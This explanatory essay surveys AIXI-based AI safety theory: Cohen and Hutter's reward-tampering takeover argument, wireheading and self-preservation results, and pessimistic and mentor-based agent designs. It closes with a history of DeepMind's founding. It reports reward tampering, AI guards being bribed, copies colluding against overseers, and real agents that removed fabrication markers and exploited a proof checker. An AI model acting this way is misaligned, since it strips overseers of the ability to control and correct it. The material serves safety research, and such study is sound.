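They start by giving the designers an unrealistic advantage. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers have therefore specified what they want correctly. But two theories explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. One is that reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

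Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth more than the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the theory that its reward comes from the box.
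4. Testing the theories is cheap.
5. Some of the actions open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward, even against human opposition.
6. An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and its reward matches the number on the paper. This refutes the theory about the box, so the agent now tries to maximise the number the camera sees. Under the last two assumptions, it can then take control of the camera and stop people from interfering.

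In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that a camera and a piece of paper would not be enough for the agent, because it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. They conclude that it would compete with us for every joule on Earth.

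Small risks matter a lot to an agent with a long horizon. Suppose the agent already receives a reward of 1 per step and has a one-in-a-million chance of losing all its future reward. It can cut this chance to one in ten million by taking a precaution, but would give up 10 steps of reward. The precaution raises its expected total reward if the horizon is longer than about 11 million steps, which an agent acting a thousand times a second would complete in about three hours.

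### Objections to the six assumptions

Some critics deny that trained systems pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward is a tool for selecting programs rather than a goal the programs pursue. The interviewers on Hear This Idea compare this to breeding from the best performer in a litter of dogs, none of which has to know that a selection is going on. Evolution likewise selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make this their main aim.

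Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must work out what counts as success in each one. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation whatever we call it. He adds that evolution is slow and can't select for behaviour in situations that haven't happened yet, such as a world with sperm banks, whereas developers can train a program on imagined situations. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning what to do from feedback, but it is weaker for a system that receives no reward after training and has settled habits that serve it well enough.

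Cohen doesn't think the assumption of rational planning must hold, because he has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone tries to prevent this.

Whether the agent considers both theories depends on the task. For a chess program, the theory that it gets reward for winning is far simpler than one about a planet, a computer and a signal that someone could intercept. Cohen thinks such a program would never test the second theory. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.8 a step, testing the camera theory means giving up one step's reward, and control of the camera would add 0.2 a step. If the agent gives the camera theory a 10 per cent chance, the test is worthwhile when more than 40 steps follow it. At a one-in-a-billion chance, more than 4 billion steps must follow. A general assistant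 that already needs to understand cameras and computers has much less reason to consider the camera theory far-fetched.

Running an experiment makes sense only if enough reward is at stake, so an agent that cares about only the next few rewards may have no reason to run one. Cohen has trouble imagining how an agent that optimises only its next hour of reward could take over the world. But designers must also make sure that the agent can't stop the clock that ends the hour.

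Taking control may be impossible. Everyone who has tried to conquer the world has failed. Cohen answers that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to take control, and that an advanced agent would probably find it. This is a guess about the world rather than a result about agents, and it doesn't hold for a machine whose actions can't affect anything outside a sealed room.

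One interviewer suggested that the agent would instead change the memory cell that stores its reward, because that would be easier. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would also have to secure the memory cell, which would give it the same reason to seek power.

People might also use other AIs as guards to help them win the contest. Cohen thinks the most advanced agent could offer the guards maximum reward forever to stand aside, and that reward maximisers would accept. Setting two equally capable agents against each other, one trying to raise the reward and the other to lower it, also seems unstable to him, because the first small advantage could decide the outcome. His bribery argument is convincing if the guards are also long-term reward maximisers, but a guard that cares only about the next hour would have little reason to accept an offer of reward forever.

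Cohen doubts that a weakened version of the argument applies to less capable agents, because an agent that can't take over would be shut down for doing anything that looked bad. If he is right, an agent's good behaviour while people can still stop it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't.

### Would a wirehead stay busy?

In a talk on the safety of superintelligence, Hutter conjectured that an agent that had gained control of its reward would go on protecting itself and acquiring resources, and he invited doctoral students to prove or disprove this. Others have guessed that it would go idle, because every plan that keeps the reward at its maximum earns the same total, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer a complicated plan to sitting still. It might sit still until its electricity ran out. A more hopeful version of this guess is that the agent would alter itself until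 it needed almost no resources or thought to keep receiving its reward.

Those plans are equally good only if sitting still is perfectly safe. If there is any chance that someone will unplug the machine, a plan that reduces this chance has a higher expected reward. The agent may also lose no reward by taking precautions, since the tampered signal can stay at 1 while it works on them. But precautions have risks of their own. Cohen notes that when an agent is almost certain of maximum reward forever, doing something that nobody has done before becomes less attractive.

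Ring and Orseau give partial support to Hutter's conjecture. They consider an agent that has a delusion box, in an environment that can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The agent can get a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program remains intact. Under these conditions, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

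Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in this position might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, so self-preservation doesn't necessarily require taking over the world. They also consider only a special case with two possible programs, so the conjecture remains open. An agent will take precautions only if it understands that damage to its hardware would end its reward, and AIXI lacks a proper model of its own hardware.

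### An agent that must try everything

An agent can also destroy itself without tampering with anything. Mathematicians call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Early mistakes don't count against the agent, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that meeting this standard is dangerous.

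Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 1,000 times without any benefit and decides never to press it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one so far but gives maximum reward forever after the 1,001st press. The agent would never get that reward, so it isn't optimal in every environment. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, so to be optimal in every environment, an agent must press the button infinitely often. It must also repeat every other course of action a program can describe, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

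If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 presses is about 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent, and with unlimited presses the chance falls to zero. The agent can avoid this only if its destruction stops being possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". They argue that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an agent without any such means must have lost much of its freedom to act.

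The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. The agent will eventually cause a particular disaster for people unless it stops having opportunities to do so. The proof assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that had reached heaven could safely stop exploring. A similar result holds for a weaker kind of optimality, which requires good performance only on average over time, if the opportunities keep coming up often enough.

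*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq had a stronger guarantee than any earlier reinforcement-learning agent, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that its way of exploring would get it destroyed or incapacitated.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, so an agent might work safely for centuries first. Designers also don't have to require optimality in every computable environment. One co-author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful, but staying alive requires accepting that kind of ignorance.

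AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59 a step on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever yield a reward drops to about 1 per cent. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

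This caution doesn't make AIXI safe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

### An agent outside its own world

In AIXI's formula, programs produce the agent's percepts but not the agent itself, which calculates its actions outside the world and sends them in. A real robot's computer is part of the world, and a falling shelf could crush it.

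If AIXI controlled that robot, it could learn that a blow breaks the robot's arm, because the arm belongs to the world it models. But its formula assumes that it will choose the best available action in every future cycle, so it can't represent the possibility that a blow to the computer would make it plan badly. It could capture some of the consequences of that damage by considering a world in which its commands stop having any effect, but it would still assume that it plans perfectly.

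Orseau and Ring began to treat the agent as part of its environment in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), a companion to the delusion-box paper. They let the environment read the agent's code. The agent could rewrite that code so badly that it could no longer pursue its aim, which made it mortal. In the delusion-box paper, the environment could also change the code. Orseau and Ring later proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can alter, so that an agent's limits of time and memory come from the environment.

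AIXI's mathematics contains a basic notion of death. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. For example, the only two possible percepts might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying in this step. They prove that a reward maximiser treats such a death exactly like being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0.

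Because death is worth 0, whether the agent avoids it depends on an apparently harmless choice of reward scale. If each step of life gives a reward of 0.8, ten more steps are worth 8, so the agent avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, ten more steps are worth −2, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues proved both results for an agent that knows its environment and has an action that brings certain, immediate death. The result for positive rewards supports the self-preservation part of Hutter's conjecture, but only for an agent that knows its environment.

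AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and a dangerous one where each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death, and it is actually in the dangerous one. Its chance of surviving 20 steps is about 12 per cent. If it does survive, it will treat this as evidence of safety and cut the probability of the dangerous world to about 11 per cent. It will then estimate the risk of dying in the next step at about 1 per cent, although the true risk is still 10 per cent.

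Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero on the path it takes, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions are deadly. If it never jumps off a cliff, it never gets evidence that jumping is safe. An overconfident agent has less reason to protect itself, so AIXI may be a poor guide to whether more realistic wireheads would seize resources. A machine that understood its own hardware could learn about its risks by watching similar machines break.

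For years, researchers asserted several failures of this kind without stating them precisely. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define these failures and prove that they occur. They focused on a version of AIXI that applies the universal prior to its own actions as well as its percepts. Predicting its own actions is a step towards a self-model, but they show that it doesn't automatically prevent the failures.

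Meulemans and colleagues go further by replacing environments with "universes" that contain the agent. Their agents learn about themselves in the same way they learn about everything else, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

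This helps agents that have to work together. It also makes it riskier to use copies of one AI to guard each other, since copies that can cooperate without communicating might cooperate against the people relying on them. The theory describes ideal agents that no computer can run, so it doesn't show how well a real machine would understand its own hardware.

### Tampering in trained models

Real AI systems already tamper with the checks people use to judge them. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers that a detector needed to catch its fabrications, and AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference exploited a bug in the proof checker. Neither system resembled AIXI, so tampering doesn't require unlimited computing power or a perfect model of the world.

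These cases are weaker evidence for the rest of the 2022 argument. The markers disappeared during a search for programs with high scores, and such a search can favour cheating even if no program has a theory about reward. Some of the mathematics agents also protested against the cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable agent will pursue a high score by any means.

A model that wants to help and one that wants a high score may act identically in training, so ordinary good behaviour can't show whether a model is pursuing reward. Researchers have to create situations in which the two aims conflict, for example by telling the model that the grader will reward something the user doesn't want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with researchers at OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained models specifically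 to study reward-seeking, and in some of their experiments completing the task conflicted with honesty.

If a model changed its behaviour whenever its beliefs about the grader changed, that would support the assumption that advanced agents form theories about their reward. It would not show that the model plans far enough ahead to seek lasting control of that reward, or that it could gain such control.

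## Redesigning the universal agent to be safer

In November 2024 Hutter gave a keynote lecture called "ASI Safety via AIXI" at the University of Sydney. It was part of a two-day meeting of researchers, policymakers and industry representatives, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*. He reviewed more than a decade of changes meant to make AIXI safer. Some change the agent's goals so that it gains nothing by wireheading. Others make it wary of anything new and let a trusted mentor act for it when it is unsure. Still others limit its ambition with a short horizon, or scale its rewards so that it prefers to stop running once it becomes too powerful.

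Few researchers use the theory in this way. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* says that people who study the foundations of agency often treat AIXI as a negative example, and it names Michael Cohen as an exception. Cohen helped design the pessimistic agent of 2020 and its 2026 successor.

### Reward as evidence about a goal

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser treats reward as the goal itself. In their model, a person judges the state of the world by some standard and reports the result as a reward. The agent doesn't know the standard, so it tries to infer the standard from the rewards and then satisfy it.

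Designers could instead write the standard into the agent. A chess program whose goal depends only on the position on the board gains nothing by rigging its reward sensor. But an aim such as making people happy is hard to write down, and harder still if the agent stores its picture of the world in a form people can't read, as a neural network does.

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess agent has two theories about what its owner wants:

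| Theory | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner dislikes losing | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The owner likes losing | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the second theory assigns a reward of 1 to a loss, so the agent would become certain that its owner likes losing. It values this plan at 1 and keeping the position neutral at 0, so it fakes evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter proved that, without a further rule, such an agent values each action as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

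Their rule allows an action only if the predicted probability of each reward appearing on the sensor equals the probability that the owner would give that reward to the resulting state, according to the agent's current beliefs about the owner. If the agent loses and rigs the sensor, the sensor is certain to show 1, but the owner has only a 1/3 chance of giving a 1, so the rule forbids the action. The rule allows losing without rigging the sensor, but the expected value of that is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

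Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes knows beforehand that they will see milk. The rule excludes such actions and still lets the agent learn from genuine rewards.

Under the rule, the value of an action depends only on the resulting state and the agent's beliefs about the goal, so the agent gains nothing by rigging the sensor. Designers don't have to list the possible forms of tampering. Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with five situations and four sensor settings, one of which always showed the maximum reward of 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose that setting. In most versions of the test, the rule limited the redesigned agent's choices to states with an accurate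 sensor.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions as an open question. It also assumes that the two predictions match whenever the sensor is accurate. To make them match, designers need to know some states in which the sensor is accurate. Two such states were enough in the simulation, which had ten possible goals, but nobody knows how many a realistic agent would need, or how much a slight mismatch would matter.

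The agent's own sensors are part of the state of the world, so one possible goal is for the sensor to show a high number. An agent that considers this goal likely still has a reason to rig the sensor. This is the camera theory from the argument about the box and the camera, and the designers have to keep it out of the agent's list of possible goals.

### Replacing reward altogether

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI so that designers can choose its goal. AIXI scores a possible future by adding up its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum with a utility function, which assigns a number to the whole history of actions and percepts. Designers can choose any such function, within one limit.

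Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change total utility only slightly. They do this to exclude goals that have no best plan. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t for pressing a button for the first time at step t, it earns 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

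Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to value the probability that AIXI leaves unassigned when some of its programs stop producing percepts. Martin and colleagues treated it as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that reading and suggest that the probability could equally represent total ignorance about what comes next. They then use a formula called the Choquet integral to give the unknown part its worst possible value.

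The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, then 1/8 and so on.

| How the agent values the unknown part | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
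| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward −100 | 1 | −66 |

An agent that assumes the worst takes the risk in the second row, because the worst outcome it can consider is a reward of 1 at every step. Assuming the worst makes an agent cautious only if its designers let it consider bad enough outcomes. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two interpretations agree.

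The worst-case formula has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate its values from below. This isn't generally possible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that another way of distributing the missing probability might be better.

Letting designers choose any goal doesn't remove the danger of wireheading either. These utility functions depend on what the agent observes, so the agent may fake its observations, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did. Designers would have to find a goal that false observations can't satisfy and specify it correctly.

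### Pessimism and precedent

Designers can also leave the goal as it is and make the agent more cautious. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.9. A novel action gives a reward of 1 with 98 per cent probability and otherwise leads to the worst outcome the agent considers possible. If the worst outcome has a reward of 0, the novel action's expected reward is 0.98, so the agent takes it. If the worst outcome has a reward of −100, the expected reward is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the agent chooses the safe action. The two actions are equally good when the worst outcome has a reward of −4.

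Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, kept rewards between 0 and 1 and made the agent plan for the worst case. It works as follows:

1. The agent ranks its theories of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fixed share of the total, such as 95 per cent. This share is its degree of pessimism.
2. It calculates what each plan would earn under each of these theories and counts only the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
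3. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it picks one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case figure is 0.

Suppose the 2 per cent in the example is the probability of a rival theory in which the novel action earns no reward. A 95 per cent pessimistic agent ignores that theory and risks the novel action. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent takes it into account, values the novel action at 0 and chooses the safe one.

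Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. Their safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, never be the first to cause a given event. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designers don't need to describe the event or be able to recognise it.

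The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, both worlds fit the evidence equally well, so the agent can't rule out the imaginary one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering that world, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Its chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where β is the degree of pessimism, w is the starting probability of the real world and c is the probability of the imaginary world relative to the real one. If c is 1/1,000 and w is 1/2, the agent must be 99.9995 per cent pessimistic to keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent. Cohen has acknowledged that an agent cautious enough to trust might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. The theorem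 guarantees that requests for help will become rare, but gives no time by which this will happen.

However, the agent can outperform its mentor rather than just imitate it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5, so it averages 0.75. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect it to outperform people at harder tasks too, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain.

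Pessimism may also discourage wireheading. If a pessimistic agent isn't sure whether its reward depends on people's satisfaction or on the reward signal itself, it judges tampering with the signal by the first theory. Tampering would earn little under that theory, so the agent has less reason to try it. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and think reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

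### Golden Handcuffs

"Golden handcuffs" are pay and benefits so generous that an employee won't risk leaving. Ebtekar and Cohen gave the name to an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number that the designers choose. Once experience has taught it to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It maximises expected reward as AIXI does, with two exceptions:

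- If its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step.
- At random times, a mentor takes over for longer, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

If L is 100 in the earlier example, the agent takes the safe action. If the novel action were the only one available, its value of −1.02 would be below the threshold and a mentor would decide.

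The random handovers become rarer but longer. With the schedule from the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, they take up the following share of the agent's time:

| Step | Chance that a handover starts | Length in steps | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 460 | 4% |

A human mentor would therefore be in charge for most of the first million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow trusted programs to be mentors, which would make this schedule more practical.

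They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best mentor. They proved that the number of steps in the first T at which the shortfall exceeds any fixed tolerance grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 1 per cent of the first million steps and 0.1 per cent of the first billion. Cohen and Hutter's earlier theorem gave no rate.

But the constants are enormous. Suppose L is 100, there is one mentor, and the real world takes 100 bits to describe. The main bound, which limits the total of the squared shortfalls, then guarantees nothing for about the first 2.6 × 10¹⁹ steps, because even the worst possible agent would satisfy it until then. An agent that acted a thousand times a second would need about 800 million years to take that many steps. It might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

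The safety theorem no longer depends on the complexity of the real world. If L is at least 2^(K+C), the agent never causes an event before a mentor has, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant that depends on the reference machine. The argument is similar to the 2020 proof. The agent's prior includes worlds that turn terrible as soon as the event happens, and if L is large enough, even a tiny probability of such a world outweighs anything the agent could gain.

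If a mentor causes the event by mistake, the agent still can't cause it right away. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the event must happen 36 times before the agent can cause it. When the event first happens, the agent also hands control to a mentor, who can shut the agent down.

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the theorem requires. A 10-bit event needs an L of about 1,000 times a constant, and a 50-bit event needs about 10¹⁵ times the same constant. A larger L also means the agent may call for help more often. With the same 100-bit world and discount factor, the expected number of calls for safety is at most about 7,000 × L. For an L of 100, that is 700,000 calls over the agent's whole life, but for an L of 10¹⁵ the limit is so high that the agent might never do much on its own.

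### Could the guarantees hold in practice?

Both designs depend on safe mentors. A mentor needs to know a safe action, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. The mentor does have to act in whatever situation the agent has created, though, and a careful driver who never skids may not know what to do if handed the wheel mid-skid. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how well mentors could avoid disasters in such situations.

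Mentors also limit what the agent can achieve. If no mentor could cure a certain disease, the first cure would be an unprecedented event, and the agent would avoid it. The agent can still do familiar things better than its mentors, as the coin example shows. But people want superintelligence largely for results that nobody has achieved before, and the theorem applies to those results just as it does to disasters. Bolder mentors would allow the agent to achieve more, but somebody would have to show that they were safe.

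The proofs assume that the real world is one of the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, its starting probability is zero and the guarantees no longer apply. The assumption is mild for an agent that considers every computable world, but the real world contains the agent's own hardware, which AIXI's hypotheses leave out. A practical program would also consider far fewer hypotheses.

No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly. Cohen and Hutter's version can be restricted to theories that a computer can run within a given time, but it would still be far too slow, and it would then protect only against events that a program can recognise quickly enough. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their design, since some researchers think these networks succeed by approximating Solomonoff induction. But an approximation that predicts well might not keep the agent safe. The imaginary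 worlds that make the agent cautious produce the same percepts as the real one until disaster strikes, so a network that learns only to predict can ignore them without becoming less accurate.

Researchers have also developed mentor methods outside universal AI. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone only if the current state is close to ones it has already asked about. A program can check this far more easily than it can consider every computable world. Over its whole life, the agent is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, which is hard because small risks add up.

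The assumption that dangerous events are simple to describe is the hardest to judge. "Everyone on Earth has died" is a short sentence, but the program has to recognise the event from the agent's record of actions and percepts. If that takes a 1,000-bit program, L must be at least 10³⁰¹ times the constant. A complicated disaster may begin with something simpler, such as the agent's first use of a particular machine, and a smaller L could stop the disaster there. But the agent is then just as wary of harmless things it hasn't done before. Its millionth step, for example, is new and easy to describe, so with a large enough L the agent would hand that step to a mentor.

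Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the design could also fail if the agent built a successor without the handcuffs, because a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the new machine. If "building a successor" is simple enough to describe, the theorem implies that the agent won't be the first to do it. But an agent could also write a useful program that gradually becomes a successor, and it is much less clear that a short description would cover that.

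## Legg's route from Lugano to DeepMind

Two years after urging people in his thesis to prepare for superintelligent machines, Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Google bought the company in 2014. Its founders drew ideas, colleagues and money from several places, only some of which were connected to universal AI.

### From Auckland to Lugano

Legg had already studied Solomonoff's theory when he met Hutter. In 1996 he completed a master's degree at the University of Auckland under the mathematician Cristian Calude, with a thesis called "Solomonoff Induction". He later reused small parts of it in the chapter of his doctoral thesis that introduces AIXI.

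He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to Upcoming (2009), an events site that advertised one of his talks. One employer was Webmind, a start-up founded by the researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2002 Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". TIME notes that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but that Legg thought of it independently and popularised it with Goertzel. The book came out in 2007, with chapters by Hutter and Schmidhuber.

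The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for Legg's doctoral research at IDSIA. He thanked it for supporting "blue-sky research" that many other agencies wouldn't fund. But one chapter of his thesis, on temporal difference learning, is fairly practical. In this method, a program estimates how much reward will follow each situation, then corrects the estimate when the next situation turns out better or worse than expected.

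If the program estimates the value of its present situation at 4, receives no reward and moves to a situation it values at 6, then its first estimate was too low by 2, ignoring discounting. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 4.2, and a rate of 0.5 raises it to 5. Programmers usually choose the rate by trial and error. In unpublished handwritten notes, Hutter had derived formulas that set it automatically, according to how much experience the program has of each situation. Legg checked the derivations, picked the most promising formula and tested it. It beat the standard methods in every test, though its advantage over one of them was modest. Before he met his DeepMind co-founders, Legg was already working on ordinary reinforcement learning, the field that would make the company famous.

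After his doctorate, Legg won a Swiss postdoctoral grant and the $10,000 Canadian prize of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. NZEdge mentions a postdoctoral post in finance at the University of Lugano. By October 2009 he was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London (UCL).

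### Meeting Hassabis

In a talk advertised on Upcoming that month, Legg planned to cover Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues. He would then ask whether AI researchers could learn anything useful from the brain, and whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

Demis Hassabis, whom Legg met at UCL in 2009, had come to the same subject through games. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, writes that Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13, and that as a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, a video game that sold 15 million copies. He later ran his own games studio, closed it in 2005 and began a doctorate in neuroscience. One of his papers reported that people with amnesia also have difficulty imagining new experiences.

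In August 2010 Hassabis told the Singularity Summit, a conference near San Francisco, that he wanted to build AGI by borrowing the brain's methods. Studies suggested, for example, that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them. He rejected trying to write down all the rules of thought, an approach that had disappointed researchers in the 1980s and 1990s. He also rejected copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel works by examining a computer's transistors.

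This differed from Legg's starting point, AIXI, which was not based on the brain. But Legg had argued in his thesis that the neocortex might use a single learning method throughout, and Hassabis hoped to find a method of that kind. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a political activist. The three officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010 and set up in an attic across the road from UCL. Their mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

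### Why a company, and why Thiel paid for it

A university was an unpromising place for the project. Legg had described AGI as nearly taboo among academics, and he knew that few agencies would fund speculative work. Hassabis had already managed a studio of programmers and had a plan to fund research by designing games. This evidence is circumstantial, but it helps explain why the founders chose a company.

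The founders also had a safety motive. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. As long as the money lasted, controlling their own company would let them decide what to build and whom to tell.

DeepMind's first large investment came from Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor who funded the Singularity Summit. All three founders had some connection with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, he talked about the tension in chess between the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023),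 Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and decided to invest at that first meeting. He had never invested in a company outside the United States, and the founders had to persuade him that London was a sensible place for one. He contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

Chess got Hassabis his meeting with Thiel, but it doesn't explain why Thiel invested. Hodson recounts a 2009 talk in which Thiel said his biggest fear for the future was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, adds that Thiel liked the investment partly because it went against prevailing opinion.

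The man who supplied 70 per cent of DeepMind's first money was mainly afraid of delay. He didn't necessarily oppose safety work, but he had little reason to ask the founders to slow down. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Elon Musk, another investor, had told Hassabis that people could escape the Earth's dangers by colonising Mars, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow them there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk, who hadn't considered this, invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

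### How much of the theory reached the laboratory?

In 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without being told the rules. The same code learned seven games, beating earlier programs at six and a human expert at three, including *Pong* and *Breakout*. The program receives observations and rewards and has to do well in a variety of environments, which resembles Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

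The resemblance could have other causes. Reinforcement learning was already decades old, and Hodson traces DeepMind's interest in it to Hassabis's fascination with games and neuroscience. The Atari program stored its past experiences and learned from them repeatedly, much as Hassabis said the brain does in sleep. It did not use Solomonoff induction. Unlike AIXI, it was model-free, using a neural network to estimate how much reward each joystick movement would eventually bring.

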